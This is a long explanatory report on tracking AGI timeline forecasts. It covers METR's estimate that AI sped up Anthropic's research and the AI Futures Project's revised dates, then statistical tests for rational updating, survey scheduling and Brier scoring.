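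In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to ten, but the match adds little support. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual speed-ups don't produce an equal speed-up for the company. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

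### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues published new dates. They first converted METR's findings into the quantity that their model uses, the acceleration due to AI alone, and got 1.7x. A simple way to reach that figure is to raise the overall acceleration to the power of AI's share:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The same formula shows how much depends on METR's two uncertain numbers.

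| Overall acceleration | Due to AI, at a share of 80% | Due to AI, at a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 2x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 3x | 2.4x | 1.7x |

Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues calculate that 1.7x is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, so the mechanism that had lagged furthest behind the scenario was now ahead of it.

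They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways, mostly by extending recent trends.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential trend in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
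| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker than it looks, because several use data from the same company. The uplift trend consists of the self-reports that METR distrusts, and one version of the fourth method uses them too. The trends in the first three rows also leave out any further speed-up from automation, so if that speed-up continues, the true date would be earlier.

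Filtering means running the existing model and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. This required no manual changes to parameter ranges. But a filter this strict keeps only runs from the far edge of the August distribution, in which several uncertain values may have had to be extreme at once. Those runs can match the 1.7x for the wrong reasons and still determine the date. Adding a requirement of a 1.2x acceleration in May moved the date later, because runs that matched both figures were typically growing more slowly than runs that matched only November's.

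The filter also treats 1.7x as if METR had measured it exactly. Suppose METR's findings were ten times as likely if the true figure is at least 1.7x as they would be if it is lower. A starting probability of 4% would then rise only to about 29%:

(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 0.29

Raising the probability from 4% to even odds would take findings 24 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The factor of ten is invented, and forecasters who doubted their own model should have started above 4%. Still, a factor as high as 24 is hard to justify from the public evidence alone, given that METR was willing to accept 1.3x.

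The authors' forecasts are more conservative than the filtered result. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They name METR's report as the largest single influence, so new evidence caused most of this revision. The revision is larger than the change in dates because the milestone also changed. April's headline date was mid-2028 for the automated coder, while November's is 2027 for a more demanding system.

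### Doubts about the acceleration

METR's main figure depends on which models it counts. Across alternative analyses, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and with models from every developer it is 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. In the first case, some of the measured acceleration is not real. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look faster by comparison.

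Epoch's public index shows no such acceleration. It rose steadily by about 14 points a year up to September 2026. Part of the difference comes from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. A single jump would matter less for timelines than a faster rate, because it might not happen again.

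In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart to test that idea. A jump at Mythos fitted the data quite well, but only if the trend afterwards was 1.63 times as steep as before. The user concluded that the pace had probably been about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and had reached double the old rate only recently. The user also warned that the error bars are so large that the pattern could be noise.

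The 80% share is harder to check than the acceleration itself, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that figure. Other causes are possible. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four capability measures had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a major factor. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

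Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders can't test the judgement on which the AI Futures Project based its largest update.

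The company's agreement also provides only limited confirmation, since both parties were interpreting the same data. Chan and Huamani report disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

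Some of the evidence was older than the November report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. The company's system cards then gave at least 1.5x for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7x for Claude Haiku 5.5. Part of November's revision therefore reflects when outsiders learned of the acceleration more than when it began.

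### Do the swings discredit the model?

Kokotajlo's published dates went from 2028 to late 2029, back to mid-2028 and then to 2027, all within twenty months. A sceptic could reasonably ask what use a model is if its date follows the latest news. Thezvi thought that the acceleration had been obvious for some time, and that anyone who made a major update in November had previously made a mistake.

The list of dates exaggerates the swings because it mixes three milestones and a lowered threshold. The 4% is stronger evidence against the model because it was the model's own estimate. If METR's figure is roughly right, the August distribution was probably too narrow. One surprise doesn't prove this, since an outcome with a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 such forecasts, but this one came within three months and concerned the speed-up from AI, on which the rest of the model depends. The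 AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, working separately, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, so the error was not unique to this model.

The case for revising a model in public is that outsiders can see such an error. A forecaster who had only said "around 2029" in August could have said "around 2027" in November without revealing that anything had gone wrong. Because the group had published distributions for both the speed-up and the arrival date, readers can tell which part failed and see that the assumption behind much of the December 2025 delay was the one that later looked mistaken.

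That defence justifies publishing the revisions, but it doesn't make the new dates reliable. Lifland and colleagues call their search for the cause of the error highly preliminary and have reached no strong conclusions. Until they find the cause, the filtered model keeps the structure that failed in August. Its match with METR's figure doesn't support it, because they chose its runs to match that figure. A fair test needs figures they haven't used. They could publish the filtered model's distribution for AI-driven acceleration in spring 2027 and compare it with the next outside assessment.

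## Telling a change of view from drift and noise

A forecast date can move even when nobody has learned anything new about AI. It drifts later as years pass without the event, and in a repeated survey it also varies because each wave samples different people. A real change of view is easiest to recognise in answers to a fixed question, such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035.

### What a rational forecaster can expect

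On a fixed question, a rational forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. This is the martingale property:

p(now) = E[p(later)]

Suppose someone gives AGI by the end of 2035 a 30% chance, and expects next year's models either to raise that to 50% or to lower it to 20%. The average is 30% only if the rise has a one-in-three chance:

1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 20% = 30%

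If the forecaster thought the rise and the fall equally likely, the average would be 35%, and they should say 35% today.

In this example a fall is twice as likely as a rise, so the forecaster can predict the direction of their next revision. That isn't an error, because a rise would be twice as large as a fall. In an essay on predictable updating, Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, calls it a common misconception that the direction of a revision should never be predictable.

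Questions with a deadline show this clearly. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2035, and thinks it equally likely to arrive in each year that begins without it. The yearly chance is then 5.5%. If 2027 passes without AGI, the probability falls to 36.5%, because there is one year fewer for it to happen. The forecaster is 94.5% sure of this fall in advance, yet the rule holds:

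5.5% × 100% + 94.5% × 36.5% ≈ 40%

It is therefore normal for a probability to fall by a few points each quiet year. A steady rise deserves more suspicion, because each increase has to more than offset that fall.

Revisions point to an error when the forecaster could have predicted them on average. Carlsmith's essay is about the probability of a catastrophe from AI, but the pattern he describes could affect timelines too. His explicit beliefs had allowed for rapid progress in language models, yet he still reacted when he tried the new ones. Forecasters can check for this in advance. Suppose someone at 30% sees an 80% chance that a model will complete month-long software projects by 2028, and would raise their estimate to 45% if one did. That outcome alone contributes 0.8 × 45% = 36% to their average future estimate. This is already above 30%, so either the 30% is too low or 45% would be an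 overreaction.

The rule also means that the chance of a probability ever reaching k times its current value can't be more than 1/k. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance should therefore think it at most 50% likely that they will ever give it 10%. But this is no reason to hold back a correction, and Carlsmith advises anyone whose old probability now looks badly wrong to say "oops".

Outsiders can check whether a forecaster's past revisions predict later ones, even though they can't see what the forecaster expects. If a forecast is efficient, its revisions should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests, so a rise tended to follow a rise. This happens if, for example, news justifies raising an estimate from 30% to 50% immediately,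 but the forecaster raises it to 35%, 40%, 45% and then 50% over a year. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) found that forecasters processed news slowly, in a way that suggested an aversion to large, rapid changes.

A group's average forecast can also move gradually in one direction even when each member updates immediately. If a different fifth of a panel hears of a result each quarter and immediately adds 20 percentage points to their forecasts, the panel's mean rises by four points a quarter for five quarters. A run of revisions in one direction is therefore stronger evidence of error when it comes from one person than when it comes from a survey.

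### How a median date drifts when nothing happens

A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later just because time passes without AGI. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster spreads their probability evenly over the next 20 years, which puts the median at January 2037. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2032, they have 15 years left to spread it over, and the median becomes the middle of 2039. It has moved 2.5 years later without any other news.

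The rule still holds for the probability of arrival by January 2037. That probability falls from 50% to 33% over those five years, which offsets the 25% chance that AGI would have arrived during them and raised it to 100%. Trackers see the median move later because they only keep tracking it if AGI hasn't arrived.

If F is the original curve and t years have passed without the event, the new median m is the point at which half of the remaining probability has been used up:

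F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2

How far the median drifts depends on the shape of the probability curve. With a constant yearly chance of about 3.4%, the median is always 20 years away, so its calendar date moves one year later every year. The date can move even faster, for example when a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a theory on which AGI arrives within the next 10 years and a 40% chance to one on which it arrives in the century after that, with all years equally likely within each period.

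| Forecast | Median at the start | Median after five quiet years | Move in calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 20 years | 10 years away | 7.5 years away | 2.5 years later |
| Constant 3.4% a year | 20 years away | 20 years away | 5 years later |
| Two theories | 8.3 years away | 17.5 years away | 14.2 years later |

AGI seems further away in the last row, though the forecaster has made no mistake. Five years have passed without AGI, which lowers the probability of the optimistic theory from 60% to 43%.

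A tracker should therefore compare a new median with the one the old curve gives after ruling out the years that have already passed. Joining Müller and Bostrom's 10%, 50% and 90% dates with straight lines and ruling out the years up to 2024 moves the median from 2040 to about 2046. If the same respondents had again given a median of 2040 in 2024, their view would have moved about six years earlier, even though the headline date had not changed.

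Drift can fully explain some delays, such as the later dates Metaculus gave in 2025 and 2026 for weakly general AI, but not the three to five years that the AI Futures Project added to its model's timeline within eight months.

### Is AGI always 20 years away?

People have long joked that AGI is always 20 years away, implying that forecasters learn nothing. A constant yearly chance of 3.4% would produce exactly that pattern without any error. But someone who had held this view since 1956, when the Dartmouth Conference brought together the founders of AI research, would have seen seventy years pass without AGI, which they gave only a 9% chance:

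0.5^(70/20) ≈ 9%

After a wait like that, most people should have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance, which would have moved their median later, unless progress had given them a reason to raise that estimate again.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away against 95 dated predictions, reducing each to a single year. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Those shares are high for a ten-year band, but about two thirds of the predictions fell outside it, so "always" is an exaggeration. Armstrong and Sotala call the experts' cluster weak evidence, and were more troubled that experts and non-experts gave such similar answers.

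They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread to the whole set, and inferred that newer predictions might share the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that this comparison suffers from selection bias. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, as have the two shorter ones from 1990 and the shortest from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set. So failed predictions should look shorter than the rest. If they look the same, people's predictions have probably changed over time, which is the opposite of what the joke implies.

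AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the same collection, with 65 predictions left after removing survey summaries, duplicates and repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. The share expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, a gap that chance could easily produce. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence about the long run. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, all putting AI less than 30 years away.

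The collection also reflects a few groups of people more than the field as a whole. Muehlhauser (2016) traced about 70% of the forecasts to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The attribution of some famous early predictions is also doubtful. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

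Muehlhauser's sources do include one person whose date moved later. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would surpass the greatest human scientists in 1978, and in 1970 he put an "ultraintelligent machine" at about 1994. His date moved 16 years in eight years, twice as fast as it would have under a constant yearly chance of success. That needn't mean he had lost confidence in the technology. In 1959 he had called it only "odds on" that anyone would build a useful artificial brain within a century, so his probability distribution had a long tail, and the median of such a distribution moves later quickly as years pass without success.

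In the AI Impacts surveys, the median wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The passage of time alone could have shortened it by at most eight or nine years.

### Testing whether a forecaster moves too much

Forecasters can also change their minds too often. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring every change in a probability and adding up the squares. If the question eventually gets an answer, a rational forecaster who starts at probability p has an expected total of:

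E[Σ (change in probability)²] = p(1 − p)

The total includes the last jump, to 0% or 100%. For example, the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0%, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

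For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected total of squared changes is 0.25. A single jump to 0% or 100% produces that total, as do 100 moves of five percentage points, since 0.05² = 0.0025. A forecaster who moved five points every week would reach 0.25 in under two years, before making the final jump to 0% or 100%.

This would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because 0.25 is an average and the total could be well above it by chance. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total above about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true 5% cutoff is near 1.31. A forecast that moved five points a week would take ten years to reach even 1.31.

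A single question can never show that someone's estimates move too little. In the earlier example, the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 starts at 40%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the probability falls to zero in nine small steps, with a total movement of only 0.018. The expected total is 0.24 because it also includes the cases in which AGI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%.

The test works better on a forecaster's answers to many questions. Too much movement suggests that people overreact to news or neglect what they already knew, and too little suggests that they underreact or give too much weight to their existing view. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found 20% more movement than there should have been.

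That seems to contradict Nordhaus's finding that forecasters adjust too slowly, but both could be true. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AGI forecasters do the same, they will revise their estimates too much in response to each week's benchmark scores and too little when a major result appears.

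Careless reporting also looks like excess movement. Random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points in each stated probability adds an average of 0.005 to movement per revision. Over fifty revisions, that would add 0.25, as much as the total movement expected of a forecaster who starts at 50%.

The test doesn't work on a crowd whose membership changes. Suppose half of a platform's users always say 30% and the other half always say 70%, and the published forecast follows whichever half visited last. A move from 30% to 70% and back adds 0.32 in squared changes, more than the 0.21 expected from a start at 30%, though nobody has changed their mind. Even a fixed group's average can break the rule, because its members may hear the same news at different times. A tracker should therefore run the test on each forecaster's own record.

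It also doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of average dates, however erratic, could be likely for some rational person, so the tracker also needs to know how uncertain that person was. If someone sees a small chance that AGI won't arrive until the year 3000, moving one percentage point of probability from 2040 to 3000 delays their average date by almost ten years.

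### Sampling error between waves

When each wave draws a new sample, both dates contain sampling error, and the errors combine. If the standard errors are s₁ and s₂, then:

Standard error of the difference = √(s₁² + s₂²)

Suppose two waves give 2047 and 2042, each with a 95% interval of three years either way. The five-year shift is statistically significant even though the intervals overlap, because the interval for the difference is 4.2 years either way. If each wave's interval were four years either way, the margin for the difference would be 5.7 years and the shift would not be significant.

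There is no simple formula for the standard error of a date read off an averaged curve, so an analyst can bootstrap the difference between two waves' dates. The analyst repeatedly resamples both waves, recalculates the two dates, and subtracts one from the other. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% interval for the change. In a panel, the analyst resamples people and keeps each person's two answers together. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, a panel gives as precise an estimate of the change as two separate samples that are each more than three times its size.

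The same sampling error moves the median further where the curve is flatter. The published HLMI curve for 2023 rises by nearly two percentage points a year before the median and by only about half a point a year after it. Raising the whole curve by two points therefore moves the median about one year earlier, while lowering it by two points moves the median about four years later.

The curve for full automation of labour (FAOL) is even flatter. A straight line between its 50% and 80% dates reaches only 52% by 2164, the median date from the 2022 survey. The real curve bends, so its value there is probably somewhat higher, but the 48-year move in the median between the two surveys still corresponds to a change of only a few percentage points in probability.

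Testing a single date can miss a change elsewhere on the curve, and testing several dates raises the risk of a false positive. One solution is to test the largest vertical gap between the two waves' curves, measured at the same calendar years. The analyst first adjusts the older curve for elapsed time, because the test may otherwise pick up drift. The analyst then shuffles respondents between the waves many times and counts how often the largest gap is at least as big as the original one. For a panel, the analyst instead swaps each person's two answers at random, much as Zhang and colleagues did with the people they recontacted in 2019. A significant result rules out only chance, so a change in who replies could still be the cause.

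### A checklist for a reported shift

1. Check that both figures use the same event, conditions, question format and method of combining answers.
2. Find out whether the same people answered. If not, compare the makeup of the two groups.
3. Remove the elapsed years from the old curve and recalculate its median. Only the difference from that date needs explaining.
4. Express the shift as a change in probability for one fixed year, to see whether a flat curve has exaggerated it.
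5. Look for an interval around the difference, not just around each date.
6. See whether the 10% and 90% dates, and related milestones, moved in the same direction.
7. If one person made the revision, ask what they learned and how likely they had thought it beforehand. News they had fully expected should have been in the old forecast.

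## Choosing how often to update

Waiting longer between readings makes it easier to tell a slow change of view from sampling error, but harder to say what caused the change.

### How often the sources update

Metaculus users can change a forecast on any day, while AI100's experts report every five years. The other regular sources fall in between, including the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI. The index grew out of AI100, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

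| Source | Recent rounds | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Continuous | A day or less |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Eight waves from June 2025 to May 2026 | About six weeks |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025, April, August and November 2026 | Three to four months |
| AI Index | Ninth edition in 2026 | One year |
| AI Impacts | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Six years, then about fourteen months twice |
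| AI100 | 2016, 2021, 2026 | Five years |

Updates can come later than planned. The AI Futures Project published its update for the second quarter of 2026 in August because it was busy finishing other publications and changing its model, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Even when survey waves are frequent, a particular question may not be repeated often. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, first repeated a question after nine months.

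Only some of the sources publish their costs. AI Impacts pays about 2,000 people $50 each, so a survey costs roughly $100,000 in payments alone. Each respondent spends about 15 minutes on it. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, or about $62,000 a wave at one wave every six weeks. The panel costs less per wave than the AI Impacts survey but several times as much per year. Both figures are incomplete because the panel has had another funder and the $100,000 excludes staff time.

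Panel members also spend much more time. An expert who takes the median 44 minutes a wave and answers every wave spends more than six hours a year on the surveys. Superforecasters take 90 minutes a wave, or about 13 hours a year. Murphy and colleagues note that the Pew Research Center aims for ten to fifteen minutes per survey in its public opinion panel.

Some forecasting panels demand even more. The RAND Forecasting Initiative pays its professional forecasters a monthly rate for ten hours of forecasting. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*, members must complete at least 80% of its surveys, roughly 15 to 25 projects every six months, for $200. At only $8 to $13 a project, the people who join presumably enjoy forecasting, and a senior engineer at an AI company may be harder to keep on a panel.

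### The delay before publication

AI Impacts collected its latest survey answers in December 2024 and published them about 21 months later, in September 2026. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked for newer survey results in an online forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, about fourteen months before they were published.

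AI changed a great deal before AI Impacts published the researchers' answers. OpenAI released o1, which had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, in the month the researchers were answering. By publication, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 24 times as long. Over the same period, the top score on Epoch's index rose from about 142 to 167, and Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 and declared it saturated. The 2042 date shows what the researchers thought before these changes, so it was a mistake to read it as their opinion in September 2026.

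The delay affected specialists too. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues gave 2047 as the median from the most recent large survey of experts, although AI Impacts had collected the answers behind the 2042 date about a year earlier.

Just before a new survey comes out, the age of the newest public answers is the interval between surveys plus the publication delay. For AI Impacts in September 2026, the interval was 14 months and the delay was 21, for a total of 35 months. Running the survey every seven months with the same delay would have reduced the total to 28 months. Publishing within three months, as Grace and colleagues did with their preprint of the 2023 results, would have reduced it to 17 months without more surveys.

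Faster publication seems feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute published results from its eighth wave 22 days after the wave closed, though its second wave took eight weeks. AI Impacts could release a preliminary estimate within weeks and correct it later. Corrections moved the estimated date from its 2022 survey by only one year, but in 2024 it removed 472 of 2,052 responses, so it would need to warn readers that the preliminary estimate could change.

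Speed can also reduce accuracy. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast five days after METR's report and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a short post about the fifth wave left out nuance from the full report.

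### How far apart two waves should be

Suppose each wave draws a new sample and gives a median date with a standard error of 1.5 years. Opinion is moving steadily, so that the date gets 0.4 years earlier every month. The standard error of the difference between two waves is:

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.12 years

The expected shift has to exceed twice that, or 4.24 years, which takes:

4.24 / 0.4 ≈ 10.6 months

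The two waves therefore need to be about 11 months apart. Even then, the tracker has only about a 50% chance of detecting a shift of two standard errors, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the observed shift as to enlarge it. A gap of about 15 months would raise that chance to 80%.

How often to update depends heavily on how fast opinion is moving. If we keep the invented standard error but use the speeds at which the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved, we get very different intervals.

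| Period | Movement per month | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 0.014 years | 26 years |
| 2022 to 2023 | 0.93 years | 4.6 months |
| 2023 to 2024 | 0.36 years | 12 months |

Nobody could have known in 2022 which of these speeds to plan for. Updating about once a year would have suited the most recent period but been too infrequent for the one before.

Adding waves in between helps only modestly. If the tracker ran a wave every month and fitted a straight line to the results, the trend would reach two standard errors after nine waves, spread over eight months. That is less than three months sooner than with two waves, and it requires four and a half times as many respondents. Splitting the same number of respondents between two large waves would shorten the necessary gap to about five months. AI Impacts can't easily make its waves larger, because it already invites every author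 it can reach at its six venues.

Asking the same people again is more practical. If their two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the necessary gap falls from 10.6 months to 5.8.

These calculations assume that estimates move gradually. A sudden jump of ten years would be obvious at the next wave, however soon that was. For jumps, frequent waves mainly help narrow down when the change happened.

### Asking too often

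Frequent surveys can wear people out. Some drop out, and others copy their last answer or stop thinking about the question. The institute's panel shows no sign of collapse. In the second wave, 335 experts and superforecasters took part, and 264 people answered both the first and eighth waves. These numbers don't measure how carefully the remaining members answered, but the length of their written explanations might give some indication. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words in the first three waves, and a steady fall from that level would be a warning.

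Asking people the same question repeatedly can also change their opinions, an effect known as panel conditioning. Someone who gives an AGI date several times a year may start reading about AI progress and become less like the experts outside the panel. Murphy and colleagues also give panellists background information and past data with each question. This probably improves the forecasts, but it makes them less representative of what other experts think.

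Economic surveys provide evidence of conditioning. In the US Current Population Survey, the unemployment rate is higher among households answering for the first time than among those in later interviews. In *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, Kim and Binder (2023) found that repeat participants in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey gave lower inflation forecasts and became less uncertain about them. The effect on AI experts may be smaller, because they already know far more about their subject than most households know about inflation.

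A third danger is that people respond to whatever was in the news that week. The institute's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon the institute gives as 3 hours 6 minutes (Naam gives 4 hours). Someone who answered on 7 May could therefore have had very different information from someone who answered on 9 May. Recording the date of each answer would let an analyst compare people who answered before and after the addition, though those who answer late may differ in other ways too.

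Frequent publication can also make forecasters less independent. *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines* (2026) charts successive forecasts by well-known forecasters. Its author gets an intuition from the chart about how people may update soon, and treats that as a reason to update now. If many forecasters did the same, one person's revision could spread through the group without any new evidence about AI.

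### Asking too rarely

When updates are far apart, opinion can shift and return unnoticed. Someone who asked Kokotajlo and Lifland for their AGI dates only in early 2025 and spring 2026 would have missed most of their move to later dates and back. AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys gave nearly identical dates for HLMI, but opinion may have shifted and returned in the six years between them. Zhang and colleagues found little movement in 2019, which makes a large swing before then less likely but doesn't rule one out between 2019 and 2022.

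Long gaps between surveys also make it hard to link a shift to an event. For example, the HLMI date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Quarterly surveys might have shown whether that move began before GPT-4 came out or only after the two widely publicised letters about AI safety in 2023.

Annual data can have the same problem. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in about a year. By the next edition of the index, the benchmark could measure almost no further progress. The problem is far worse for a review done every five years. As Smith reports, AI100's 2026 panel concluded that few people had predicted five years earlier where AI would be now.

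### Combining fast and slow surveys

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of experts on the economy, began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. The bank sends out the questions soon after the government publishes its first estimate of GDP for the previous quarter, so everyone has the same new figure before answering. Most questions concern the next few quarters or years. The bank asks about average growth over the next ten years only once a year.

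AI surveys could copy both practices by asking about next year's time horizons every quarter and about the date of AGI once or twice a year, and by attaching the same short summary of recent evidence each time. But AI researchers may be less willing than the economic panel's members to keep answering. Many of those members forecast the economy for a living, whereas most AI researchers have no professional need to put a date on AGI.

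A fuller schedule could combine three kinds of survey:

- **A large survey** every year or two, drawn from a broad list such as AI Impacts' six venues, to measure opinion across the field.
- **A small rotating panel** every quarter, to follow changes in the same people's views.
- **Extra waves of that panel** after specified events, to measure the immediate response.

Suppose the panel has 300 members and each stays for eight quarters. The organisers would replace 37 or 38 people each quarter, which would limit fatigue and let them test for conditioning. If newcomers recruited in the same way consistently answered differently from people in their second year, the repeated questions might be responsible. One quarter's newcomers would be too few to show this, so the organisers would need to combine at least a year's newcomers.

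Large economic surveys already rotate their members. The Current Population Survey interviews a household for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it for four more. The New York survey keeps people for up to a year. Rotation is therefore workable, but it doesn't prevent conditioning, which occurs in both surveys.

The organisers should choose the triggers for extra waves in advance. If they decided in the moment, they would probably survey people after impressive releases and skip disappointing months, so too many readings would come from peaks of excitement. Sarma and colleagues suggest planners revisit their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, and a survey could use the same threshold. The survey would also need triggers for slow progress, such as nine months without a longer time horizon on METR's tests.

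An extra wave should contain only one or two questions and close within a week. Comparing each member's answer with their previous one could make it quite precise. If individual changes in the chance of AGI by 2040 had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 300 replies would give the average change to within about 1.7 points either way. The organisers should ask again two months later. If the average rose six points after a release but was only two points above its original level in the follow-up, most of the initial response would have faded.

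Survey waves timed around events have worked in economics. For *Central Bank Announcements* (2019), Lamla and Vinogradov surveyed US consumers shortly before and after Federal Reserve press conferences, whose dates they knew beforehand. The announcements had no measurable effect on average beliefs. A survey run only after surprising news could easily have missed this result. AI companies rarely announce release dates so far ahead, so a tracker would usually have to use its last quarterly wave as the "before" reading, and other news could shift estimates in the meantime.

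For AI timelines, each part of this schedule has some support, but nobody seems to have tried the whole schedule. The closest thing to an event-triggered update is the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which a handful of people produced in response to a report whose timing they hadn't planned for. The Forecasting Research Institute could test the schedule most easily, since it already has the panel and the members' earlier answers.

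## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Nobody can properly score AGI dates yet, because by most definitions AGI hasn't arrived, and a forecast of 2050 can't be judged in 2026. Trackers instead score the same people on nearer events, such as next year's benchmark results. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores and AI revenue would rise, while people who expected little change in jobs and economic growth have so far been right.

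### How the scores work

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Suppose someone gives a 70% chance to AI winning a mathematics competition, which it does, and 20% to AI writing a bestseller, which it doesn't. Their score is (0.3² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.065. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25 whatever happens.

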